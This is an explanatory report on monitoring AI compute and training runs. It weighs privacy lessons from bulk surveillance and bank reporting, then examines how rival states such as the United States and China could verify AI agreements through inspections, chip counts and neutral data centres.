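Enforcing a compute threshold requires only the customer's name and chip-hours, but a person or software has to read users' requests to enforce a rule about what people may ask a model to do.

The more detailed machine measurements are, the more they can reveal about users. A cluster's total network traffic each minute reveals little about any one user. But chatbots often send their answers a word at a time, and in 2024 Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* that the sizes of the encrypted packets could reveal the topic of about 55 per cent of answers. Several companies have since disguised the packet sizes. A regulator looking for training runs doesn't need readings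 from individual connections, so it should collect only the totals.

### Telephone records in the United States

Democracies have collected data in bulk before, and official reviews describe the results. From late 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) gathered records of nearly all calls handled by certain telephone companies. The records included the phone numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what was said, and the agency kept them for five years.

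The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) explains how analysts searched the telephone records. One of 22 NSA officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a number was associated with terrorism. An analyst could then retrieve the numbers that had been in contact with it, and repeat this step twice, each time starting from the numbers just retrieved. If each phone had been in contact with 100 others, a single search could reach a million phones.

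The board, an independent agency within the executive branch, had access to classified files. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The programme also supplied extra leads on people already under suspicion, though these largely duplicated the FBI's own work, and it saved investigators time by helping to show that some foreign plots had no American connection.

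The board saw no sign of deliberate abuse and blamed the programme's many breaches of the rules on its size and complexity. One breach involved an alert list that the NSA automatically compared with new call records every day. In early 2009 the government admitted to the secret court supervising the programme that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had passed the suspicion test.

That court had accepted the government's legal argument for bulk collection in 2006 without hearing from any other party. Wider scrutiny began in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme. A majority of the board concluded that the statute did not authorise the programme, though the Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014) notes that the members were divided. A federal appeals court also found the programme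 unlawful in May 2015, and Congress replaced it the next month.

Under the new system, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to approved numbers. This was narrower, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the agency still received 434 million records (including duplicates) covering more than 19 million phone numbers in 2018. That year the NSA began deleting everything it had received since 2015, because companies had sent some records that it had no right to hold. It shut the programme down in 2019.

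### Data retention in Europe

The European Union left the records with the companies from the start. A 2006 directive made telephone and internet companies keep data on everyone's communications and locations for between six months and two years, so that police could request them. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data could help, but they objected to the lack of limits. The directive covered nearly everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime and people bound by professional secrecy. It did not require a court or other independent body to approve access in advance, tie the storage period to any objective need, or guarantee that companies would destroy the data afterwards.

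The Court later set out what governments could do instead. *No General Obligation for Data Retention* (Jurius, 2017) summarises a ruling that national laws may not impose general retention either, but may require targeted retention to fight serious crime. According to *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), the Court does allow general retention to protect national security. In 2024 it also let a government keep everyone's IP addresses to pursue ordinary offences, provided the addresses were kept strictly separate from other data so that officials could not piece together people's private lives.

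This separation may become more important, because in September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed extending the approach to all traffic and location data. The Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) explains that the separation would have to last for the entire storage period. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who were just beginning to deliberate. A compute regulator could do the same by storing customers' names apart from their machine readings and joining the two only when an account crossed a threshold.

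The Court has also ruled that software may scan everybody's communications data only for national security and for a limited time. The authority must publish general information about the scanning, the software must use criteria fixed in advance rather than learn its own, and a person must review every positive result. The ruling may not apply to a data centre's power readings, which reveal much less about private life than phone records do. A government that wanted to scan chatbot logs would find the ruling harder to avoid.

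Governments have been slow to comply. EDRi, a digital-rights network, says in its *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool* that the vast majority of member states ignored the rulings and kept illegal laws. France uses the national-security exception, and one scholar cited in *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) argues that this has made general retention the rule there. Italy in effect keeps some data for six years. As of July 2026 the European Commission was considering a new law, but González Vidal and Mildebrath thought its prospects uncertain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

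Evidence that retention works is thin. A 2020 study for the Commission found that police could not say reliably how many cases had depended on the data. A 2026 study of 11 member states did find that crime fell after governments introduced retention, with a delay of at least a year. Crime apparently fell because people felt watched, since the researchers did not trace the fall to more arrests and prosecutions. That feeling of constant surveillance was one of the harms that concerned the Court in 2014.

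### Reports from banks

American banks have a role similar to the one proposed for compute providers. They must send the Treasury a suspicious activity report when they suspect a crime and a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash. The ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) records 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, or 12,870 a day, and 20.5 million currency reports. Spending half an hour on each suspicious activity report would occupy about 800 officials every day of the year.

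How useful the reports appear depends on whether one counts the investigations that used them or only those they started. Bramwell (2026), in *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*, reports that the US tax agency's criminal investigators used them in 94 per cent of investigations in fiscal 2025. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting law, points out that suspicious activity reports started only 11.7 per cent of the agency's investigations. Both figures can be true, because a report may help an investigator who already has a suspect. Compute records would probably also be more useful for checking a tip from an employee than for finding a violation unaided.

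Most of the routine cash reports go unread. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted about 167 million reports over ten years. Law enforcement agencies opened only 5.4 per cent of them through the Treasury's search portal, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), although some agencies also searched their own copies. Adjusting the $10,000 threshold, which dated from 1972, for inflation would have raised it to $72,880 by 2023 and removed at least 90 per cent of the reports each year since 2014.

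Banks also have an incentive to report too much, since they risk a penalty for missing a crime but rarely for sending an unnecessary report. A compute law that punished only missed violations would give cloud companies the same incentive. Officials could counter this by telling providers which reports had been useful, but they would first have to record that information. In 2022, GAO found that law enforcement agencies largely did not do this for bank reports (ABA Banking Journal, *Government watchdog*, 2022).

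### How purposes expand

Once a government has a useful database, other officials want to use it. In a submission, EFF (2025), an American digital-rights group, cites British local authorities that used data collected under a law intended for serious crime to pursue the minor offences of truancy, littering and dog fouling. It also cites an Irish police officer who abused the country's data-retention system to get an ex-partner's phone records.

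By fiscal 2023, 472 agencies and more than 25,000 people had access to bank reports, according to FinCEN (2024), the Treasury bureau that collects them. About 1,500 of that year's suspicious activity reports concerned terrorist financing, and about 1.75 million concerned fraud. Investigating fraud is a proper use of bank data, but people who accepted the system because of terrorism might not have expected so many more reports about fraud.

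Compute records would attract similar interest. Tax inspectors could compare a company's chip-hours with its declared income, and publishers suing over copyright would want to know what data a developer trained on. Customs officers could search the same records for smuggled chips. Each request might be reasonable, but granting them all would turn a safety register into a general-purpose record of the industry.

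Monitoring can also require more detailed data even when its purpose stays the same. The 2024 US cloud proposal was about large training runs, but Lu points out that providers might have ended up examining customers' training data to judge whether a model could aid malicious cyber activity. A legislature can prevent this by listing the permitted data and purposes in the statute, so that officials need a new vote to expand either.

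### The same data under authoritarian conditions

Suppose police want to find the organisers of a protest. They ask a chatbot company for every account that requested help with a leaflet about it, and the company can supply names because it has verified its users' identities. Request times show who was active before the protest, and earlier conversations may mention friends or employers. Where courts are independent, the company can challenge the demand and a newspaper can report it. In China, the company would have little chance in court, and publicity could put it in danger.

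Chinese police have identified an anonymous user from the kind of account records that providers keep for every customer. In 2004 Yahoo gave investigators records that linked an anonymous email account to the office of the journalist Shi Tao, who had sent censorship instructions to a website abroad. A court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison.

Governments can use even household electricity readings for repression. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined a police app used in Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app directed officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity. A data centre's total power use doesn't expose individuals in this way, because it combines the activity of thousands or millions of people.

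Records of AI use would add to these powers because people tell chatbots things they would not put in an email. OpenAI found a Chinese campaign against dissidents by examining one user's requests, and a government could use the same access to look for dissidents. The data could also harm people who are never arrested. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board expected bulk collection of phone records to discourage journalists' sources, campaigners and others from lawful contacts they wanted to keep private. Someone who expects the police to read chatbot logs may likewise avoid asking about a banned book or a strike.

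Democratic governments have misused personal data as well. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and in 1964 sent him a recording with an anonymous, threatening letter. A Senate committee exposed the campaign in the 1970s, and Congress created the foreign-intelligence court in 1978 in response to such abuses. Correction took more than a decade and came after King's death. It depended on a legislature that could investigate the FBI and publish the results.

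### Does a narrow compute check avoid the problem?

Supporters of compute monitoring can reply that their proposals are very different from a database of everyone's calls. A chatbot's users are not the compute provider's customers, so their names do not appear in its billing records. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A rule that covered only customers of that size would exclude nearly every private person.

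This is a good reply as long as the rule stays narrow. Even then, a leak could hurt the companies it covers, since a rival or a stock trader would pay well to know that a developer had just begun a training run five times larger than its last. EFF warns that compulsory retention creates central stores of sensitive data that attract hackers, and a national register of training runs would be a small but valuable target.

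The reply becomes weaker if the threshold falls. Barnett's estimates imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls at least threefold each year, so a regulator would have to lower the threshold at the same rate to keep covering that capability. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and shows the smallest job the rule would cover after five years, again at $2 per chip-hour.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after five years | H100 chip-hours | Cost |
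|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $139 million |
| Factor of 3 | 4×10^23 FLOP | 290,000 | $570,000 |
| Factor of 10 | 10^21 FLOP | 700 | $1,400 |

With a threshold of $570,000, the rule would cover many start-ups and university laboratories. At $1,400 it would cover students and hobbyists, and the government would have a list of a large share of the people who train models. It might be better to let some capable models escape the rule than to lower the threshold that far.

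Records of small customers can also be sensitive. If a newspaper suddenly rents many chips to search a leaked archive, its name and the date may be enough to alert the government to the story. The hourly readings that Xiamen collects on each corporate customer are far more than a threshold check needs. A narrow check would not collect them and would discard the records of anyone well below the threshold.

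The reply doesn't apply to rules about how people use models. Chip-hour counts can't show that someone asked for help with a weapon, so to enforce such a rule, a government must rely on the company's screening or get access to conversations.

### Comparing the safeguards

Engineers can build part of each safeguard into the equipment, but each one also depends partly on people who can say no to the government.

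| Safeguard | What engineers can build in | What needs independent institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Meters that record only totals | A legislature that can refuse requests for more data |
| Short retention | Automatic deletion | Someone to confirm that no copies remain |
| Separating collector from investigator | Separate databases with separate keys | Agencies that don't answer to the same official |
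| Warrants for content | Encryption with keys that only the customer holds | Judges who can reject an application |
| Public reporting | Automatic counts of searches and alerts | A press and an opposition free to use the figures |
| Outside audit | Access logs that officials can't alter | Auditors whom the agency can't dismiss |

Collecting less data is the strongest of these safeguards because nobody can steal, leak or reuse data that don't exist. It also has the clearest drawback, since investigators can't go back for details that nobody recorded. González Vidal and Mildebrath report that Microsoft, a major compute provider, has asked the EU to limit any retention duty to data that companies already hold. A compute law could similarly limit retention to the billing records that providers already keep.

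Short retention hinders investigators less than they might fear. When the Commission reviewed the old directive in 2011, about 70 per cent of the data that police requested was no more than three months old, and about 90 per cent was no more than six. Training runs can last nine months, so a compute regulator might need to keep totals for a year. Cankaya's verification design works better when job records are kept longer, but the company could keep those records while the regulator held only the hashes.

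But courts can still demand records that a company holds, and they can override its promise to delete data unless the law protects that promise. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

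Separating the collector from the investigator works only if officials cannot get around the separation. EU law forbids police to use data for a less important purpose than the one that justified keeping them. But Mildebrath and González Vidal note that France appears to let investigators of serious crime obtain data that companies stored for national security, provided an order to preserve the data is issued first. A compute regulator could make such reuse harder by giving names to one agency and usage figures to another, each with its own encryption key. If both agencies answered to the same minister, though, the minister could order them to combine the data.

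Warrants require approval from someone outside the investigation, whereas the NSA's own officials applied its suspicion test. Warrants also suit training better than deployment. A judge has time to consider an application during a month-long training run, but a chatbot answers in seconds, so any live screening of conversations has to happen inside the company, without a warrant.

The regulator should publish how many alerts the programme produced, how many were false, how many led to a penalty and how many searches other agencies made. The number of alerts alone would not show whether the programme was achieving much. The law could also make the programme expire unless the legislature renewed it in light of these figures.

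Outside auditors can find faults that the public can't see. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) examined who had access to bank reports. According to FedScoop, the inspector general found that FinCEN had not complied with several data-protection requirements, and many of the problems involved its agreements with other agencies. But auditors can do this only while they are in office. The privacy board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, while the NSA was collecting phone records daily, and it lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed three members.

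Built-in safeguards don't depend on officials to enforce them, and they can protect people from later governments too. If a meter has never recorded customers' names, a new minister can't search its old readings for them. But a government that controls the equipment can order new software or a different meter, much as Britain tried to make Apple change its encryption. Apple could withdraw the feature and challenge the order in court, while a Chinese computing centre told to start sending customers' prompts would have no comparable way to resist.

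## Can rival states monitor each other, and does their political system matter?

Rival states have monitored each other's weapons for decades, but mostly where the checks revealed little about anything else. AI data centres are harder to monitor because the machines that might be used to break an agreement may also do secret military and commercial work. Political systems matter too, though less than the design of the agreement. The Soviet Union secretly violated a treaty without inspections on a huge scale, but largely complied with one that let American inspectors live beside a missile factory.

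### The transparency-security trade-off

Rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though an agreement should often be cheaper for both sides than an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a "transparency-security trade-off". The verifier needs enough information to be confident that the prover is complying, but the same information may help the verifier to attack.

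In the model, the prover can secretly invest in new weapons and decides whether to open itself to monitoring. The verifier can respond with sanctions, weapons of its own or war. The prover's investment may fail, but if it succeeds, everyone finds out. The prover loses the benefits of the deal if the investment succeeds or the verifier detects it.

Suppose avoiding an arms race saves the two states 10 units between them. The secret investment costs 1 unit and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 50, so cheating has an expected gain of 4 before any punishment. The prover is deterred only if its share of the savings, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is at least 4. If monitoring detects half of the investments that haven't yet succeeded, that chance is 55 per cent (the 10 per cent that succeed, plus half of the other 90). The prover then needs a share of at least 7.3,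 which leaves the verifier no more than 2.7.

| Chance of detecting an unfinished programme | Share the prover needs | Most the verifier can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.3, more than the deal saves | No deal |
| 50% | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 5.6 |

Now suppose that the inspectors behind the 50 per cent figure also learn things about the prover's bases that would be worth 4 units in a war. The verifier would do better to break the deal and use them. More inspectors might raise detection to 90 per cent and the verifier's share to 5.6, but they might also learn things worth 8. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring catches enough cheating without revealing too much. (The full model also discounts future gains, which this example ignores.)

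Coe and Vaynman apply the idea to three sets of arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear had some basis, since American officials told reporters in 1999 that US spies had worked undercover on the UN teams. The inspections never reassured the outside world, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

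Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still the weaker of the two. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the largest warships, which each navy could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

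### Where AI data centres fall

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later studied why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They assessed 24 technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector would see.

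| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI clusters between missiles and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A training cluster is fairly easy to find, but the same chips may serve shoppers, scientists and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking one training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

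A typical large cloud site therefore belongs near the bottom right of the table, because its work is hard to identify and it has many uses. Governments can improve its position by putting declared training runs in buildings used for nothing else. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections cause less alarm. Such separation would be much cheaper to arrange before construction than after, although cloud companies would lose some of the savings from sharing machines among customers.

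### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a compute threshold in advance and let each other monitor it. The agreement would give warning of these runs without limiting their size. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if the two didn't match.

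Better software would help the secretariat find hidden runs, but Daley argues that it would also make the data more useful to spies. A series of usage totals may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of failures may show how reliable a country's computers are. Stored data also become more revealing as software improves, which helps against cheaters, as Cankaya noted, but also gives honest provers reason to worry.

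A technical improvement in monitoring can leave the two sides further from agreement, because the prover may respond by sharing less. The verifier is then less certain and asks for more access, which makes the prover more worried about spying.

Real-time checks make the problem worse because current data are usually more useful to a spy than old data. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could negotiate how long to delay the checks. A two-week delay might do little harm in a nine-month training run, but 100,000 H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and the same delay would cover about half of that time.

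States also have to decide how much verification is enough. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often they would confuse a test with an earthquake, but Daley points out that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

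Opponents of a test ban could also point out that a large underground cavity muffles an explosion. Hiding a test this way was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar arguments over compute, because somebody can always describe another way to hide a training run. Raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes about 2.3 times as many random checks, but a government has to decide on other grounds which figure is good enough.

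Earlier scholars blamed most failures of arms control on domestic politics of this kind. Coe and Vaynman reply that sceptics win these arguments because thorough inspections are usually too dangerous to accept. If inspectors could see only the violation they were looking for, governments could admit as many inspectors as the sceptics wanted.

Daley's proposed remedy is a system that separates information about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether this could work against a hostile state. A state that expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting one also has little reason to warn its rival about anything, and no equipment can change that.

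### The case that democracies would lose

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty would bind only one side. They say American companies would more or less obey the limits, because treaties in the United States are backed by law, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in leading models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. Instead of a treaty, they would cut off China's access to chips, cloud services and chip-making tools.

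A broader version of the argument is that a journalist or an employee might expose an American company that broke the treaty, whereas China's government could order everyone involved to keep quiet.

These are good reasons not to rely on a promise, but they matter less if the verifier has its own evidence. Dodge and Hochberg, however, think meaningful verification is almost impossible. They observe that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find nothing different to count. (They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote this part of their paper.) Their objection is persuasive for rules about how people use models, but weaker for a limit on large training runs, which need chips and electricity that inspectors can measure.

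Their main historical example doesn't support their view of verification either. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles between the wars, but they themselves write that the other countries knew about it and lacked the will to respond, a problem that better inspectors would not have solved.

Democracies can obstruct inspections too. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether Congress would do the same to an AI treaty. A free press can also be slow to expose secrets. The NSA had collected phone records in bulk for over a decade before the Snowden leak.

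### Studies of regime type

Researchers have measured how states vote on arms control more often than whether they comply with it. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary of a study by Tobias Risse, which covered UN General Assembly votes from 1994 to 2016, more democratic states gave more support to conventional arms control, but were more supportive of nuclear measures only when other democracies had proposed them. Democracies might similarly distrust a Chinese proposal for AI inspections, whatever its merits.

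*Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, which also uses UN votes, found that smaller states support arms control less when their rival is a major power. Rivalry between two major powers made no substantial difference to their support. So rivalry alone need not prevent an agreement between the United States and China, although voting for a resolution is much easier than admitting inspectors.

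In *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, Dothan, Kovac and Spruk say that democracies tend to comply with international law mainly in their dealings with each other. But they measure compliance by whether a state votes to condemn violations, and a government can condemn another country's violation while committing its own.

Authoritarian governments also differ among themselves. Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, found that the institutional constraints that make treaty promises credible may not be unique to democracies. The one authoritarian type that seemed to lack them was "bossism", in which a single leader dominates a ruling party. Some scholars would put China in that category since it abolished presidential term limits in 2018, while others think its ruling party still has working institutions. Chyzh's finding suggests that China's treaty promises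 would be less credible if the first view is right.

*Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, by Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, describes a more direct test now under way: a survey of 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, democratic and authoritarian, about which hypothetical treaties they would want their governments to obey. The researchers expect officials from democracies and autocracies to differ less on technical agreements. As of September 2026, the project's list of publications, Stockholm University's *Demokrati, autokrati och internationellt samarbete (DEMCOOP)*, included no results from the survey.

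Voters' attitudes may strain a monitoring agreement even if China complies. Schmid writes in *How the rise of autocracies is reshaping global governance* (Democracy Without Borders) that citizens of democracies judge an authoritarian partner more harshly than a democratic one for the same behaviour. A US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A late declaration that would be a paperwork problem if it came from an ally could become a reason to withdraw if it came from China.

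### Soviet and Russian inspections

The Soviet Union is the best-documented case of an authoritarian state under arms control, and its behaviour varied a good deal with the checks it faced.

| Agreement | Main checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | A secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | The United States found a prohibited radar in 1983; Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 |
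| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors, some permanently on site, until 2001 | Moscow destroyed 1,846 missiles; the United States accused Russia of a new violation in 2014 |
| New START, 2010 | Up to 18 inspections a year for each side | Inspections stopped in 2020; Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The Soviet biological programme is strong evidence for the sceptics. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. Western governments suspected the truth, but state-ordered secrecy hid the scale of the programme from them for another decade, until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

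The 1987 missile treaty shows that a state can monitor a rival's weapons plant even when the rival is authoritarian. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams watched the gates day and night and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they did not enter the production halls. Monitoring could be continuous without opening those halls because a missile has to leave by the gate. A finished AI model can leave on a portable drive, so inspectors at a data centre would have to monitor the computation as well as the exits.

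New START used a similar restriction. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, but the host country could cover them to hide their design.

Both arrangements were vulnerable because either government could end them. The pandemic interrupted New START inspections in March 2020, and Russia refused to resume them after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States then lost information it had relied on for years. But it knew immediately that its inspectors had lost access, whereas a hidden violation can take years to discover.

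### American audit inspectors in Hong Kong

A more recent precedent involves China and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US regulator that inspects the firms auditing companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China refused to give it full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. More than 200 Chinese companies were at risk. China signed an access agreement in August 2022, and over 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The board chose the audits itself, read the complete working papers and interviewed staff. That December it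 announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. They would probably have found fewer if the Chinese authorities had let them see only model files. A democratic state's inspectors can therefore do useful work under an authoritarian government if that government wants something the inspectors' country can withhold. China's political system may even have helped once its leaders agreed, because the firms had little chance of resisting in court.

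Secrecy still limits what inspectors can see. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but many analysts thought Beijing wanted to keep the companies' records away from the inspectors. A state could similarly move its most sensitive AI work out of any site it had opened to a rival, which could defeat the purpose of an AI treaty.

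### Three ways to check a rival's AI

Daley's advance-warning agreement requires relatively little. Harack and colleagues designed a more demanding system and tested it under four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may quickly reduce the compute needed, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work.

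They still concluded that states could verify some agreements today, such as one to pool resources for a common project. States could also share chips or knowledge about risks, provided the state sharing them could tolerate possible misuse. States cannot yet create a system to detect and respond to computing emergencies, and might still be unable to after five years of serious effort.

To verify compliance with rules on data centres, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rivals would build, maintain and guard together. It would check each side's records against cryptographic commitments, much as Cankaya's sealed computers do inside the prover's own building. The prover would not physically control the check at a neutral site, but it would have to send its secrets outside its own facilities, and one break-in could expose both sides' secrets.

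AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a much simpler plan called whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine machines and read code, internal messages, work logs and records of computing jobs, but not change anything. AI tools would help them search the files. The inspectors could then enforce rules that can't be enforced with a power meter, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research without human direction.

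| Proposal | What each side reveals | How it would find hidden sites |
|---|---|---|
| Daley's advance warning | Planned large runs and chip use; more if the records don't match | Chip inventories, other monitoring and help from countries that host chips |
| Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre | The layout of its hardware, commitments to its work and the results of agreed tests | Satellites and intelligence agencies |
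| Whole-lab inspection | Nearly everything inside its leading AI companies | Chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity use |

Whole-lab inspection could start soon because it needs no new equipment, but it appears to run into Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off, since inspectors would see the lab's secrets. AI Frontiers argues that these secrets already leak, because employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign agencies can hack companies or bribe their staff. On this argument, inspectors would learn little that a good spy service could not already obtain.

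That is probably too optimistic. An inspector would legally get nearly all of a company's secrets and learn a good deal about its security and government customers, while a spy gets only some of the secrets and takes a risk to do so. The leading side would also lose more than the other, which makes the plan hard to sell in Washington. AI Frontiers cites the inspectors who counted warheads by hand, but those warheads could be kept under covers, whereas inspecting a whole lab would be more like reading the warheads' blueprints.

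Harack and colleagues also think human inspectors are too unreliable and too great a security risk to support an agreement alone, though inspections are comparatively quick to set up and useful alongside other checks.

### What each side would suspect the other of hiding

None of these plans works if a rival can do the forbidden training somewhere else. AI Frontiers proposes requiring chip makers to hand over detailed production and sales records, then comparing the totals with the chips at declared sites. It argues that chip production is concentrated enough for the two countries to measure confidently how many chips exist.

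But small errors in the count would matter. China's official AI capacity in July 2026 was roughly equal to 2.45 million H100s. If the count missed 5 per cent of that, the equivalent of 122,500 H100s, the uncounted chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days. The count of existing chips is much less accurate than that because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in, as Epoch AI's wide range of estimates shows. Records would work better for chips made after an agreement began, and older chips would matter less each year as they failed or became outdated.

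China would have to disclose its smuggled chips and how many chips its own factories make to complete the count. American officials would then learn which smuggling routes had worked and how far export controls had held China back, and could tighten the controls. China would probably want a promise that they would not tighten them, or an amnesty for the smuggled chips.

The United States has computing capacity it would not want to show either. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers, partly in facilities for secret and top-secret work. If all of it went to AI, it could power the equivalent of about 930,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in three days. China is very unlikely to accept an agreement that exempts such sites, and the Pentagon would hardly let Chinese inspectors inside. As a compromise, inspectors could count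 the chips going in and monitor the cables and power supply from outside, as inspectors watched the gates at Votkinsk.

A state's political system affects how easily rivals can find its undeclared sites. A Chinese analyst can learn a great deal about new American data centres for free from planning records, company accounts and local newspapers, while an American analyst has fewer such sources in China. The United States would therefore need better intelligence or more access to be equally confident.

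### American chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are authoritarian monarchies that want to become centres of AI computing and need American chips to do it. This lets the United States set conditions it could not impose on China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed under American pressure to remove Chinese equipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

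Each shipment could support frontier training. A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 35,000 GB300s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

An American regulator has several ways to check reports from the Gulf. It knows how many chips it licensed, and the American companies that help run some of the largest sites can report under American law. If a host refuses an inspection, Washington can withhold the next shipment. The host government can order a local operator to install meters or admit visitors with little risk of a lawsuit.

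But the operator and the state may be hard to separate. When the Commerce Department approved the sales, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the UAE's national security adviser. Local staff would take a serious risk by reporting a violation he wanted to hide. The conditions also become less effective as chips accumulate, because a government that already has enough for its purposes has less to fear from a halt in deliveries.

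China is further along that path. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence. He said China was trying to build its own chip industry but was probably many years behind. Access to American chips might still win some cooperation from Beijing, but much less than from Abu Dhabi.

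### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The US and Chinese governments talk about AI, but no public report up to 5 December 2026 describes negotiations on monitoring each other's chips or data centres. They held their first AI dialogue during their regular trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

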